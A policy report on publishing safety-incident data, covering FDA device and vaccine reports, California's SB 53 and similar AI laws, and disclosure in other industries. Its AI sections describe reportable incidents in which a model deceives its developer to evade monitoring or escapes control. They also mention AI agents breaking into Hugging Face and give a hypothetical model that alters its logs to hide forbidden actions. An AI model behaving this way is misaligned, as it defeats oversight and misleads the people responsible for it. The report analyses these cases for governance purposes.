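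The episode is an imperfect before-and-after test of hidden summaries because the public learned about the concealment, particular patients and the numbers at almost the same time. People may have been angrier about the concealment than about anything in the spreadsheets, and an openly published summary would not provoke anger about concealment.

The release mostly helped specialists. According to KFF Health News' *Medical Device Failures Brought To Light Now Bolster Lawsuits And Research*, ECRI ranked misuse of staplers first on its next list of health technology hazards and noted that most of the reports had previously been unavailable to the public. Pharm3r, a data consultancy, found that 44 percent of the devices in the hidden data were implants, compared with 10 percent in the public database. This fits poorly with the idea that the programme was meant to save paperwork on routine faults.

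Outsiders could also check whether the programme had followed its own rules. It was not supposed to accept reports of deaths, except some linked to older heart valves, but KFF Health News found 176 deaths in the files. Fifty-nine of them did not qualify for the exception, and only eight of those appeared to have a later correction. The FDA replied, correctly, that these 59 made up 0.001 percent of all the reports, but that does not explain why they were in the files.

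Lawyers used both the news coverage and the data. Lorraine Bonner, a retired doctor whose bowel leaked after surgery, decided to go ahead with a lawsuit against the stapler maker Covidien after reading the original story. Patients in four states filed class actions against Allergan, the maker of a recalled breast implant, and criticised its heavy use of the hidden programme. In a related suit by investors, Allergan cited the journalists' article as evidence that the FDA had permitted and even encouraged such reports. Covidien likewise said that the FDA had invited it to file summaries. A company has a much better defence if the regulator allowed it to hide its reports than if it failed to file them.

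The old records still left out what had happened to the patients. Madris Tomes, a former FDA manager who runs a device-data company, told KFF Health News that an entry might list a "biocompatibility" problem with a breast implant without showing whether the patient had developed cancer. Lenz (2019) noted in *FDA Updates MDR Program in an Effort to Increase Transparency* that the records were also available only as compressed files, each covering a year.

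Making reports public can also create a false trend. Medtronic, which owns Covidien, publicly reported 1,000 malfunctions or injuries from surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after it lost its exemption. The most likely reason for the increase is that reports had moved from one database to another. A reader unaware of the exemption could easily have concluded that the staples had become eleven times as dangerous.

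### Vaccine reports and the officials who cite them

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up in 1990, accepts reports from anyone about health problems after a vaccination. Its records are public, and opponents of vaccination have long treated them as a list of injuries that vaccines caused. In 2025, senior officials began to make similar claims.

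On 28 November 2025 Vinay Prasad, who then ran the FDA's vaccine division, emailed its staff a memo about children who had died after COVID-19 vaccination. In *Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward*, Prasad (2025) wrote that staff had examined 96 deaths reported to VAERS from 2021 to 2024 and found at least 10 related to vaccination. He called this an underestimate and wondered whether vaccination had killed more healthy children than it saved. News outlets obtained the memo the same day.

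Prasad gave no ages, causes of death or other details of the ten cases. But he used them in the email to justify policy changes, according to *Unpacking the FDA's Black Friday Vaccine Memo*, from FactCheck.org. The FDA would stop accepting antibody levels as evidence that a new vaccine works and would revise how it approves flu vaccines. A dozen former FDA commissioners objected in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that agency staff had already reviewed the reported deaths and reached different conclusions.

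The staff review was dated 5 December, a week after the memo. Inside Medicine's *FDA vaccine chief’s memo cited 10 pediatric Covid-19 vaccine deaths* was apparently the first to report that the review had found between zero and seven vaccine deaths, not the ten cited in the memo. CIDRAP's opinion piece *Manufacturing a scandal*, published after the full document came out, gives the breakdown. Reviewers classed none of the 96 deaths as certainly caused by vaccination, two as probably, five as possibly and 62 as unlikely. They could not assess the other 27.

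"Possible" in this system means that the timing fits but something else could also explain the death. One of the five was a 13-year-old girl with severe heart inflammation who also had a virus known to cause it. Prasad acknowledged in his email that some of the ten cases were rated only as possible, but he still said all ten children had died "because of" the vaccine.

The reports led the reviewers to recommend a boxed warning and other label changes about heart inflammation, a known but rare side effect that the label had not described as fatal. They did not recommend changing who should get the vaccine. Unverified reports prompted doctors to read the medical records and autopsies, which is roughly how the system should work. Prasad's memo was a different sort of failure from a journalist misreading a total, because Prasad ran the division whose staff were carefully reading those records.

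Politicians took up the memo quickly. Senator Ron Johnson, who chairs the Senate's investigations subcommittee, raised it with Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in a letter of 15 December. Johnson (2025) also complained of nearly five years of trying to get full information from federal agencies. He later published the staff review as an attachment to a letter, giving critics the best evidence against the memo.

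At a hearing the following April, Senator Johnson cited VAERS totals directly. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Ron Johnson*, Johnson (2026) gave a figure of 17,619 deaths reported worldwide at one point in 2021 and said that charts of the data alone should have caused the highest alarm. He contrasted this with 1976, when officials withdrew a swine flu vaccine after about 25 to 30 deaths. The comparison does not account for how many people received each vaccine or how many would have died in the same weeks anyway. The number who would have died anyway was large in 2021 because the oldest and sickest people were vaccinated first.

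Johnson's other charge is harder to dismiss. In March 2021, Ana Szarfman, an FDA data specialist, warned that the agency's method for finding signals could miss some of them because of "masking", in which reports of a reaction to other vaccines make that reaction stand out less for the vaccine being studied. Szarfman sent colleagues an alternative analysis with about 25 signals, including sudden cardiac death. The signals don't show that the vaccine caused any of these conditions. According to Johnson, Szarfman's superiors told her to stop, and the head of the vaccine division worried that the work would feed "anti-vaccination rhetoric".

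Another email that Johnson quoted shows a drawback of openness. A CDC official wrote that the agency might have asked the FDA to stop sending weekly analyses because of freedom-of-information requests. Johnson chose which emails to quote, so they may give a one-sided picture. Still, the familiar worry about candour applies here too, because the officials who analysed the reports had a reason to write less down, just as the companies and doctors who submitted them did.

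Witnesses at the hearing defended open data on broader grounds. Jablonowski, who testified for Children's Health Defense, a group that campaigns against vaccines and that Kennedy used to lead, said that safety monitoring "behind-closed-doors should give everyone pause". One can accept this point and still think the group is badly wrong about vaccines. If VAERS had been completely secret, Prasad would still have had access to the 96 reports, but outside scientists would not, and they would have had even less chance of checking the claim.

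Outsiders needed the staff's analysis to check the claim, and the raw reports were a poor substitute. The FDA told a news site on 3 December that it would publish a report by the end of the month, but the public eventually got the document through Johnson. A regulator that releases unverified records at once but its own assessment late, or not at all, gives an advantage to whoever makes the most confident claim.

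Officials have continued to use the reports. *Were military vaccine injuries hidden?*, by the pro-vaccination group Voices for Vaccines, describes how Theresa Long, a military doctor who says she now advises Kennedy, reviewed 2,544 reported deaths of service members. Long told a court that she knows of 28 people killed by COVID-19 vaccines, but did not provide the medical evidence.

The government also wants more reports. On 8 October 2026, Kennedy's department announced a plan that includes reimbursing doctors who report suspected side effects, according to *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026). This could reduce underreporting, a serious problem, but it will also make it hard to tell whether any later rise in reports comes from the vaccines or the payments.

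### Daily publication and the lack of measurements

The FDA's move to daily publication ought to help anyone who wants to base a news story or a lawsuit on the reports. These effects have been forecast, but apparently no one has yet published measurements of whether the move has changed who uses the data, how often the press reports on it or how many people sue.

In *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, Fiscus (2026) expected more claims of vaccine injury, because more people would look at the new charts and because the charts leave out much of what happened to each patient. Fiscus, chief medical officer of an association of immunisation managers, also noted that the launch in March 2026 had drawn very little attention.

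The new system may help both sides in litigation. The law firm Reed Smith warned companies' lawyers that plaintiffs' experts could easily use it to generate misleading figures. However, everyone who opens the dashboard must first accept a statement that reports cannot establish how common a harm is or confirm its cause. The firm suggested that defence lawyers could use this against an expert who relied on the figures to show either. Reports are more useful to a plaintiff who needs to show that a company knew about a problem, and for that the date the company received them matters more than the date the FDA published them.

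The effect of faster publication on news coverage would be fairly easy to measure. The FDA sped up publication of drug reports well before device reports, so if speed matters, news stories and lawsuits citing drug reports should have increased more during that interval than those citing device reports. Vaccine reports would be a bad choice for this test because the officials who now run the health agencies were drawing attention to them at the same time.

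## California's anonymised annual report on AI incidents

The safety groups and journalists who reported on FDA data used records that named a product. California's annual report will give outsiders much less, because SB 53 limits it to "anonymized and aggregated information". Several rules also exclude some incidents entirely. The law covers so few companies that Cal OES may have to choose between publishing a nearly empty table and revealing whose model was involved.

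### Who must report, and what counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires "frontier developers" to report incidents. These are people or companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties, such as publishing a safety plan. But the duty to report incidents applies to all frontier developers, as a California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis of the bill. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report, but the penalty section does not mention smaller ones.

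Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that the computing threshold would miss the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models. US government tests had indicated that these were far easier to hijack, or to trick into ignoring their safety rules, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

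| Kind of incident | What else has to be true before a report is due |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm results |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

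A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

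Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights and used them secretly, the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to an injury, which the developer might never discover. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes this gap, in which a developer sees the theft but cannot see harm outside its own systems. The paper argues for earlier reporting when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

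SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition, in which stolen weights also count if they lead to property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not change what a developer has to report.

Any early warning from California's report will depend almost entirely on the deception clause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) makes a similar point, that a clause like this determines whether an event that has not yet caused harm is reportable. The developer is the first to judge whether an event meets the clause's two qualifications. A company could honestly conclude that its model had lied to get around a monitor but that the lie did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

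California said that the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has since asked for a stronger law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The annual report could therefore list no incidents for a year in which alarming ones occurred.

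### From discovery to review

A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, so a report can be on time and still describe something that happened months earlier. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police instead of Cal OES. The developer probably must still report to Cal OES within the 15 days, though the wording is somewhat ambiguous.

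The reporting form has to ask for four facts:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it involved a model that the developer was using internally

These are a minimum, so Cal OES can ask for more. If it doesn't, it may not learn how many people were harmed, what caused the incident or what the developer did afterwards. A developer that finds out more may amend its report but does not have to. Cal OES could count incidents by date, kind and whether the use was internal, but without standard codes like those in the FDA's device reports, it would have to work out severity and cause from a short free-text description.

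Members of the public can also report incidents through the same confidential portal. The portal's page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, belongs to the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. If an outside researcher reports that a model deceived its developer, the annual count may therefore leave that report out.

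SB 53 sets no deadline for the review, although the review date determines which annual report includes an incident. If a developer discovers an incident on 1 December 2026, reports it on 16 December and Cal OES finishes its review on 5 January 2027, the incident belongs in the public report due on 1 January 2028, thirteen months after the discovery.

A backlog could also create a false trend. If developers reported four incidents in 2026 and four in 2027, but staff reviewed only two of them in the first year and caught up in the second, the published figures would be two and then six. As with Medtronic's stapler reports, legislators would see a steep rise even though the number of reported incidents had stayed the same. Cal OES could prevent this by counting incidents by the date they happened and revising earlier years' figures as reviews finish.

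### Who can read a single report

California's constitution required the Legislature to justify exempting incident reports from the public records law. The Legislature said that disclosing them could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". It did not make the usual argument for confidentiality, that it encourages candour, perhaps because it was making the reports compulsory.

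Both of the Legislature's reasons for the exemption lose force with time, because the response to an incident eventually ends and the developer can often fix the weakness. But the exemption has no end date. A California report from 2026 could still be confidential in 2046, when the model it describes will presumably be of only historical interest. By contrast, the NTSB has to withhold its records of a foreign-led investigation for two years at most.

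Officials can see more than the public because the Attorney General or Cal OES may send individual reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 does not require them to remove the company's name first. Such sharing may be the most promising way for an incident to get onto the political agenda. A committee chair in Sacramento could use a developer's account of a serious failure much as senators used the Army's report on the Reagan National collision.

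However, Cal OES does not have to send the Legislature anything, and if it did send a report, the public would not necessarily know. That would be nearly the opposite of Birkland's simultaneous discovery, in which policymakers and the public learn of an event at the same time.

Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential as well, and only staff with a specific need may read them. SB 53 does not require any public version of them, even an anonymised summary.

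### What the annual report leaves out

Cal OES must leave out of the annual report any information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or that another law prohibits it from publishing. This is stricter than the rule for passing reports to officials, where Cal OES only has to weigh similar risks. A cautious lawyer could interpret the cybersecurity exclusion broadly. If a model escaped its restrictions by exploiting a flaw in its developer's systems, nearly any useful description of the incident would give an attacker some idea of where to find the flaw.

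When a developer redacts a safety document that SB 53 requires it to publish, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Cal OES has no such duty for the annual report. Unless it chooses to explain its cuts, readers won't be able to tell whether a sparse report means that there were few incidents or that Cal OES removed a lot of information.

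Some incidents may never reach Cal OES. The agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's, and a developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standards instead. Those standards don't have to require any report to California. If the three largest developers switched, the state's count could fall sharply even in a year when incidents rose. Because developers must declare their choice to Cal OES, it would know how many had switched and could easily publish that number beside the total.

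From the same date, the Attorney General must publish a separate anonymised summary of reports from employees whose job is to deal with these risks. Comparing the two documents could be useful even without names. If employees filed twelve reports in a year when their companies filed one, that would be decent evidence that something was wrong with either the definition or the companies.

### Whether the public will see it

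SB 53 requires Cal OES to send the annual report to the Governor and the Legislature but does not mention publication. The duty to publish comes from a general rule, set out in Public.Law's *Government Code section 9795*, that a state agency must post on its website any report it submits to the Legislature.

Under the same rule, each legislator gets a summary of no more than one page, and the full report only on request. Most are unlikely to request it, so the wording of the summary will probably matter more than anything in the tables.

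In August 2026, the first edition of the report was not yet on the State of California's list of required reports or on Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* web page, where it should eventually appear. There it will join documents about earthquake warnings, fire crews and cybersecurity grants. Like the manufacturers' public totals of stapler failures, it may have little effect unless a reporter or safety group looks for it.

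### The problem of small numbers

Critical safety incidents should be rare, given how much harm most of the categories require, so published counts may be too small to protect the companies involved. If a table shows two incidents, and each happened at a different company, both companies can subtract their own and learn that exactly one competitor had the other. Authorities that publish statistics often withhold any count below a minimum, such as three, to prevent this. SB 53 sets no minimum, but Cal OES could adopt one to anonymise the figures.

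Suppose that it did, and that California could expect four incidents a year, spread evenly over the four categories. The actual number will vary by chance. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a category follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k incidents is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where m is the average number, here 1. The probabilities of none, one and two incidents are 0.368, 0.368 and 0.184. They add up to 0.92, so in any given year a category has a 92 percent chance of holding fewer than three incidents. The chance that this is true of all four is 0.92 multiplied by itself four times, or about 72 percent. In roughly seven years out of ten, Cal OES would publish a table with four blanks.

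The total would be withheld a little less often. With an average of four incidents a year, it would fall below three in about 24 percent of years. But publishing a total alongside the categories can reveal a withheld count. If the total is ten and three categories have three incidents each, anyone can work out that the withheld category has one. Cal OES would have to remove another figure to prevent this.

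Incidents are also unlikely to be spread evenly across the categories. Deception is the only category that doesn't require harm, so it may well contain nearly all of them. Its count would then be large enough to publish in about three years out of four, but it would be the only number in the table. A rule that hides zeros along with small counts such as two would also hide some good news, such as that nobody died because a developer lost control of a model. Publishing a zero exposes nobody.

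Even with no blanks, small numbers are poor indicators. Suppose the count rises from four to eight. If twelve incidents were spread at random over two equally dangerous years, the second year would get at least eight of them about 19 percent of the time, so the doubling could easily be chance. The findings of Kristensen and colleagues suggest that some politicians may well respond to such a rise anyway, though it is hard to tell from two numbers whether they should.

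### How readers could work out the company

Few companies can afford to train models on the scale that SB 53 covers, and reporters follow most of them closely. So even if Cal OES removes every name, readers may be able to work out which company an incident involved.

Suppose SB 53 covers ten developers, and the annual report reveals that one model, used internally, deceived its developer during the summer. Without other information, each company has a 10 percent chance of being that developer. Suppose also that a company with such an incident has an 80 percent chance of attracting news stories about trouble with its internal models, while a company without one has a 5 percent chance. Only one of the ten companies had such stories that summer.

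Either that company had the incident, or one of the other nine had it and escaped notice while the stories were a coincidence. Leaving out the factors that both explanations share, their weights are:

- the company in the news had the incident: 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76
- another company had it: 9 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09

The company in the news is therefore the right one with a probability of 0.76 / 0.85, or about 89 percent. If the law covered a hundred developers, the probability would be only 43 percent with the same stories, because the incident could have happened at many more companies without making the news.

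Cal OES can protect the company by publishing less detail. If the report omitted the season and the kind of incident, many more news stories would seem to fit. If a company without an incident then had matching coverage three times in ten, the probability would fall to 51 percent. However, the public would lose most of what made the entry informative.

SB 53 itself makes public some of the information readers would need to identify the companies behind anonymised incidents. Developers must publish the release date of each new frontier model, and large developers must also summarise their assessments of its catastrophic risks. By comparing these documents with the annual report, a reader could see which models were in internal use shortly before an incident, or which companies had already described a model as inclined to deceive.

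The public will sometimes guess wrong. In the first example, people would blame an innocent company about one time in nine, and that company would have trouble clearing its name because only Cal OES and the developer that filed the report know which company it was. This is an argument for naming the company when the public is going to guess anyway.

Anonymity also protects the wrong incidents. It works best for those outsiders haven't heard of, where a release could tell people something new, and fails most easily for those already in the news, when the public knows most of the story.

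### Ways to publish more

One remedy is to add years together. With the same four incidents a year, spread evenly, the blanks disappear fairly quickly.

| Years in the total | Average per category | Chance that a category holds fewer than three | Chance that all four do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 92% | 72% |
| 2 | 2 | 68% | 21% |
| 3 | 3 | 42% | 3% |
| 5 | 5 | 12% | Less than 0.1% |

Multi-year totals would delay publication. A total for 2026 to 2028 would come out in January 2029, and leading developers replace their models much more often than every three years. Cal OES could instead publish a rolling three-year total every January, but readers could then subtract the 2026–2028 total from the 2027–2029 total to get the count for 2029 minus the count for 2026. Anyone who already knew the 2026 count could work out the 2029 count exactly. Multi-year totals seem useful to researchers as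 a supplement, but of little use for drawing attention.

Short case summaries would help other developers more than a table that reads "deception: 1". A summary might explain that a model altered its own activity logs to hide something its instructions forbade, and that staff noticed eleven days later when they compared the logs with a backup. Another developer could then check its own logs right away. MAUDE's written accounts are useful to researchers for the same reason.

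But a good summary is also easier to match with a news story, and it may not satisfy SB 53, which requires the information to be aggregated as well as anonymised. An account of one incident does not seem to be aggregated. If Cal OES had several incidents, it could perhaps describe what they had in common. Summaries also do not guarantee attention. The airline pilot's public account of a close call near Reagan National had no visible effect.

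The most far-reaching option is to name companies after a delay. Cal OES could first publish an anonymous entry, then release the incident report itself, with the company's name, two years later. By then the response would be over, most of the technical details would be out of date, and the Legislature's stated reasons for secrecy would mostly no longer apply. This would probably require amending the law, because the annual report has to be anonymised however old the incident is. If the Tempe docket is any guide, late evidence against a named company would bring news coverage but little new law.

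Companies could reasonably object that developers expecting to be named in 2029 will read the definition of an incident more narrowly in 2027. The penalty would do little to stop them, because the maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, and a developer that decides an event falls just short of the threshold may not be in violation at all. Developers already have an incentive to read the definition narrowly, though, because a leak or a lawsuit could expose a report. Delayed naming might increase that incentive only slightly, but nobody has tested this with AI companies.

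Other improvements would be easier and would reveal nothing about any company. Cal OES could publish how many reports it received, how many it had finished reviewing, how many came from the public, and how often it left something out for security reasons. Readers could then at least judge whether to trust the count of incidents. Publishing these figures seems a sensible first step, whatever the state decides about names.

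### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois has enacted a similar bill, SB 315, as Public Act 104-0538. California, New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* explains that an earlier version of New York's act tied incidents to much larger harms, such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people.

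The New York terms in the table come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422*. The Illinois terms come from the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is an earlier version than the final act.

| | California | New York | Illinois (engrossed bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident happened | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
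| Can the public request a report? | No | No | No |
| First annual report | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Contents | Anonymised, aggregated information | The same, plus other relevant safety information and proposed changes to the law | As in New York |
| Recipients | Governor and Legislature | Governor, legislative leaders and senior members of two technology committees | Governor and General Assembly |

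The faster deadlines in New York and Illinois help regulators much more than the public, because learning of an incident twelve days sooner barely shortens the public's wait when a state publishes only once a year.

The bigger difference is in what the reports can contain. New York's office can include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and the Illinois bill has almost the same clause. This gives both states a much better legal basis for case summaries than California has, although the exclusions for trade secrets and security still apply. Both must also use the annual report to recommend any changes they think the law needs, so a New York official who thinks the threshold for an incident is too high can say so there. California's Department of Technology must review some of SB 53's definitions each year, but only those that determine which models and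 developers the law applies to, not the definition of an incident.

New York also closes the gap in the federal route. A developer that follows federal reporting rules must send the state a copy of each report when it files with the federal authorities, so the state can still count the incident.

It is less clear whether New York's report will be public. The reporting section lists the politicians who must receive it and doesn't mention a website. But the sponsor's office announced in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would "publish an annual report on AI safety", which suggests the report will be public. Either way, sending it to the senior members of the technology committees by name is a good idea, because they are the most likely to hold a hearing.

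Illinois's engrossed bill would add a public document that names the company. From 2028, large developers would have to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit would cover whether the company follows its safety plan, which must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A journalist could read an audit that criticised a company's incident procedures alongside a state report that counted incidents without naming anyone. The audit would not necessarily reveal that a particular incident had happened, but the journalist would know which company to ask.

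New York's first report will give California its first outside benchmark, but the comparison will be limited because companies will often report the same incidents to both states. Matching figures would mainly show that the states count incidents in the same way, while differences may tell readers something about backlogs or the federal route. Having two summaries of the same events will also make it easier to identify a company, particularly if one state describes an incident that the other only counts.

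The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to report serious incidents, but it has no obvious counterpart to the American states' annual summaries. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* finds that the AI Act, like SB 53, mostly requires reports only after harm has happened, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. Comparisons of reporting systems tend to focus on deadlines. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with tiered timetables elsewhere. Deadlines matter for emergency response, but what an authority does with a report matters much more for putting a problem on the political agenda.

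*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The published safety plans fit that description fairly well. But incident reporting in the three states mostly informs the government, and the public gets what is left after the reports are anonymised, aggregated and edited.

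### The Carnegie report's advice

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives the most detailed guidance on implementing SB 53. It describes a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then check their claims.

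The report advises California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also counts how officials triage that information among a few early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. This is probably right, and early choices will affect the published figures too. If Cal OES sorts incidents into four categories in its first report and seven in its third, readers won't be able to follow a trend across the change. If the 2026 form has no question about severity, later reports won't be able to supply the missing data.

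Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined Cal OES, so its advice may reach the people who will carry it out. Others involved have moved to AI companies; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, is now at Anthropic.

The argument about evidence also supports publishing more than SB 53 requires. If the law exists to inform future policy, the people who debate that policy need the evidence too, and most of them do not work for the state. Outsiders cannot check Cal OES's judgement of an incident if they never learn what happened. A legislator could ask for the underlying reports, but a page with four blanks is unlikely to give them a reason to.

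## Published figures with and without company names in other industries

Other regulators have combined delay, totals and anonymity differently from California, which makes it easier to see the drawbacks of each. For example, figures on American factory pollution come out late but with company names, while Australia regularly publishes totals of data breaches without names. Economists have measured the effects of several releases that named companies, but the evidence on the effects of releases without names is mostly the order in which reports and laws appeared.

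### Old pollution figures with names

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required American factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released each year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant, with the company's name, in the Toxics Release Inventory. The first edition came out in June 1989 and covered 1987, so its newest figures were almost eighteen months old.

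James Hamilton studied that first release in *Pollution as News* (1995). For each publicly traded company in the inventory, he compared the change in its share price with the change expected from the movement of the whole market. On the day of publication, the companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value. The more pollution a company had reported, the more likely print journalists were to write about it.

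The age of the figures seems to have mattered little, probably because hardly anyone outside the companies had seen them. Pollution also tends to continue, so a factory that released a million pounds of a chemical in 1987 was probably still releasing it in 1989, whereas a plane crash is long over when the docket opens. The EPA added several heavily polluting industries in 1998, and their data became public in 2000. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland open their study of that disclosure with a remark by John Sheehan of the Adirondack Council, an environmental group, that it was no surprise that the plants polluted, "but it is news to the extent that they are polluting."

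Congress received the inventory's data partly as totals. In March 1989, three months before the official release, Representative Henry Waxman published an early figure of 2.4 billion pounds of toxic air emissions for 1987. Supporters of a stronger Clean Air Act cited the inventory's totals, and the 1990 amendments listed 189 toxic air pollutants for regulation. But Congress had been fighting over smog and acid rain for most of the 1980s, so a major bill was likely anyway. The totals probably influenced the section on toxic chemicals more than the bill as a whole.

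Reported releases fell over the following years, and the EPA gives much of the credit to publication and to the citizens' groups and journalists who used the data. That is plausible but hard to prove. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005), a Census Bureau working paper on oil refineries, noted that the existing evidence came mainly from share prices. A fall in share price shows that investors noticed a company's figures, but not that the company cleaned up because of them. Factories also faced tighter conventional rules in those years, and they estimated many of their own releases, so some of the reported improvement may not have been real.

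*Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) used data on 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions. The EPA published the same kind of data about every plant, so the difference was in how many people were nearby to write about it.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, began issuing press releases about employers that had broken the rules. According to Safety+Health's ‘Regulation by Shaming’ (2020), the policy applied to violations that led to a fine of at least $40,000, and OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications.

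The threshold created something close to an experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. If safety improves more around workplaces just above the threshold than around those just below it, the publicity is the most likely reason.

The economist Matthew Johnson used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) and found that after a press release, other workplaces complied much better with the rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. *Study*, an item in the construction trade magazine JLC, put the improvement at other facilities at 73 percent.

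Johnson also found signs that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers. If so, the method depends on workers reading about violations and being able to respond. In its summary of the research, the American Economic Association warned that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect. Whether social media could take over some of the newspapers' role is still a guess.

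This is probably the best evidence anywhere that publishing safety failures changes behaviour. It is weaker evidence for the effect of naming employers, because OSHA's website lists inspections by employer whether or not there is a press release. The workplace fined $39,000 was therefore also publicly named. The difference was that OSHA wrote up the case with the larger fine and sent it to news outlets.

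The effect did not depend on the political agenda either. Employers improved to avoid being the subject of the next press release, without any action by legislators. A release can therefore be useful even if it never leads to a hearing, provided that companies care about the people who will read it.

### Mine records in a new place

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That July Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which was mostly about banks but included a section on mines. The section required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to include their safety records in those reports. The records were already public, but the law brought them to new readers.

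In research published in its final form in 2017, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines belonging to these companies with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. After the change, injuries and citations for safety violations each fell by about 11 percent at the first group relative to the second. In a version of the research that covered 151 mine owners, injuries fell by 13 percent, according to Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. Labour productivity also fell, which suggests that the mines put more effort into safety and had not just become better at avoiding citations.

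Investors were probably the readers who mattered. Inspectors issue an "imminent danger order" when a hazard could kill or seriously hurt someone before the mine can fix it. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an earlier version of the research, found that companies lost an average of 0.39 percent of their value when they disclosed such an order to investors. Presumably, few fund managers had been checking the mine regulator's records.

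The two groups of mines may have differed in other ways. Publicly traded companies tend to be larger, and after Upper Big Branch they may have faced more pressure from inspectors, unions and their own lawyers. But if even half of the 11 percent came from the change of location, it was a very cheap improvement. The public totals of surgical stapler failures also had little effect during two years in the FDA's device database, which fits the idea that location matters. An agency may sometimes gain more by putting an existing record where the right people will see it than by releasing a new one.

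### Totals without names

Since February 2018, Australian organisations have had to report serious data breaches to the people affected and to the national privacy regulator. The regulator published statistics on these reports every quarter at first, and now does so every six months. It groups the breaches by cause, industry and number of people affected, but does not name the organisations.

On 22 September 2022 Optus, one of Australia's largest phone companies, announced that hackers had obtained customers' personal data. The breach affected as many as 9.8 million current and former customers, in a country of about 26 million people. The health insurer Medibank disclosed a breach of similar size the next month. On 28 November, 67 days after the Optus announcement, Parliament passed a law raising the maximum penalty for a serious or repeated breach of privacy from A$2.22 million to A$50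 million, or more for companies with a large turnover.

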